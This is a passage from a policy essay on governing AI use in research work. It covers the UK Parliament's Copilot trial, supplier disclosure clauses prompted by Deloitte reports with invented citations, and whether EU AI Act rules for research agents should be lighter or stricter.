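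In *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament*, Davies (2026), a senior House of Commons official, describes Parliament's trial of the full version of Microsoft's Copilot. Late in the trial, staff found that old document-sharing links might give the tool access to material it should not show. Parliament used its control over software to pause the full rollout while it checked whether Copilot could reveal information protected by parliamentary privilege.

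The trial included four agents. One searched the research service's internal site and gave promising results with little setup. Another answered questions about the staff handbook, and people checked its answers. A third helped call handlers find information. The fourth, which sorted an MP's email, never went live because it was too expensive and complex. Davies does not give error rates for any of them.

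She has also drafted an evaluation plan in which technical staff, future users and a manager agree at the start on the problem, whether it needs AI, the likely benefits and how the project might end. She wants this agreement because different groups often describe the same finished project differently. A written agreement might have prevented some of the conflicting accounts of Parlex.

### Contracts that make suppliers disclose AI use

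Many organisations buy research instead of producing it, and their own rules on AI do not automatically bind the supplier. The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid the consultancy Deloitte $1.6 million for a healthcare report that contained invented or inaccurate citations (OECD's *AI-Generated Errors in Deloitte's Canadian Healthcare Report Spark Scrutiny*). The errors led to calls for stricter rules on AI. A government that doesn't know a supplier used AI has less reason to check every reference before relying on the work.

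A procurement clause can require the supplier to disclose its use of AI. White House guidance from 2025 on buying AI encourages federal agencies to consider such a clause even for contracts that are not about AI. The clause should cover subcontractors and require the supplier to specify which parts of the work involved AI. A general statement that "AI tools may have been used" would soon appear in every report and would not help the buyer decide what to check.

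Disclosure alone also doesn't correct errors. The buyer needs the right to see the sources behind each claim and to withhold payment if they don't exist. In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm repaid the final instalment of a A$440,000 government contract, but only after an academic who was not a party to the contract found invented references in its report.

For the charity, the contract with its agent's supplier may matter more than any AI law. It could require the supplier to provide access to the logs, notice before it changes or withdraws a model, and a copy of the records if the contract ends. Contracts with staff can also bind an employer, as POLITICO found when its journalists' union won its arbitration. But usually only the parties can enforce a contract, so a reader misled by a report may have no claim under it.

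### Should the rules be lighter or stricter?

The best argument for light rules is that compliance is expensive and most desk research can do only limited harm. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), the Commission estimates the added cost for certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 each. Spread over one year of the charity's 250 morning emails, that would be roughly €95 to €160 per email. A small charity would probably give up the agent, and its staff might turn to unapproved chat tools that keep no useful records. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) similarly describes the Omnibus as supporting companies while keeping the law's risk-based approach.

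At a conference of American state legislatures in July 2026, Mark Egge argued that blanket requirements for human review are becoming outdated and that review should depend on the stakes of a decision. Rey takes this to mean that fewer decisions would need mandatory review as systems establish a track record. She prefers a fixed boundary that always leaves voting, signing and authenticating the official record to people.

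Egge is right that reviewing everything wastes attention, but an agent's track record is weaker protection than it seems. A supplier can change the model overnight, and a record of the errors people noticed leaves out the bills the agent missed.

The case for stricter rules is that nobody can reliably tell how high the stakes of a summary are when an agent writes it. The charity's email about air pollution might stay in four inboxes, or a councillor might quote it in a budget debate. South Africa's draft AI policy was a public document that made no decision about any individual, so the tool that produced its invented references would probably not have counted as high-risk in the EU. Classifying systems by their intended purpose works well for software that scores asylum claims, but less well for text that people copy from one document into another.

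Extending the full high-risk regime to every research agent would still be excessive. A modest legal duty to keep a log and name a responsible person would cost most organisations little, because keeping records is much cheaper than human review. They could then investigate when a summary turned out to matter more than expected. The AI Act imposes no such duty on systems outside its high-risk list.
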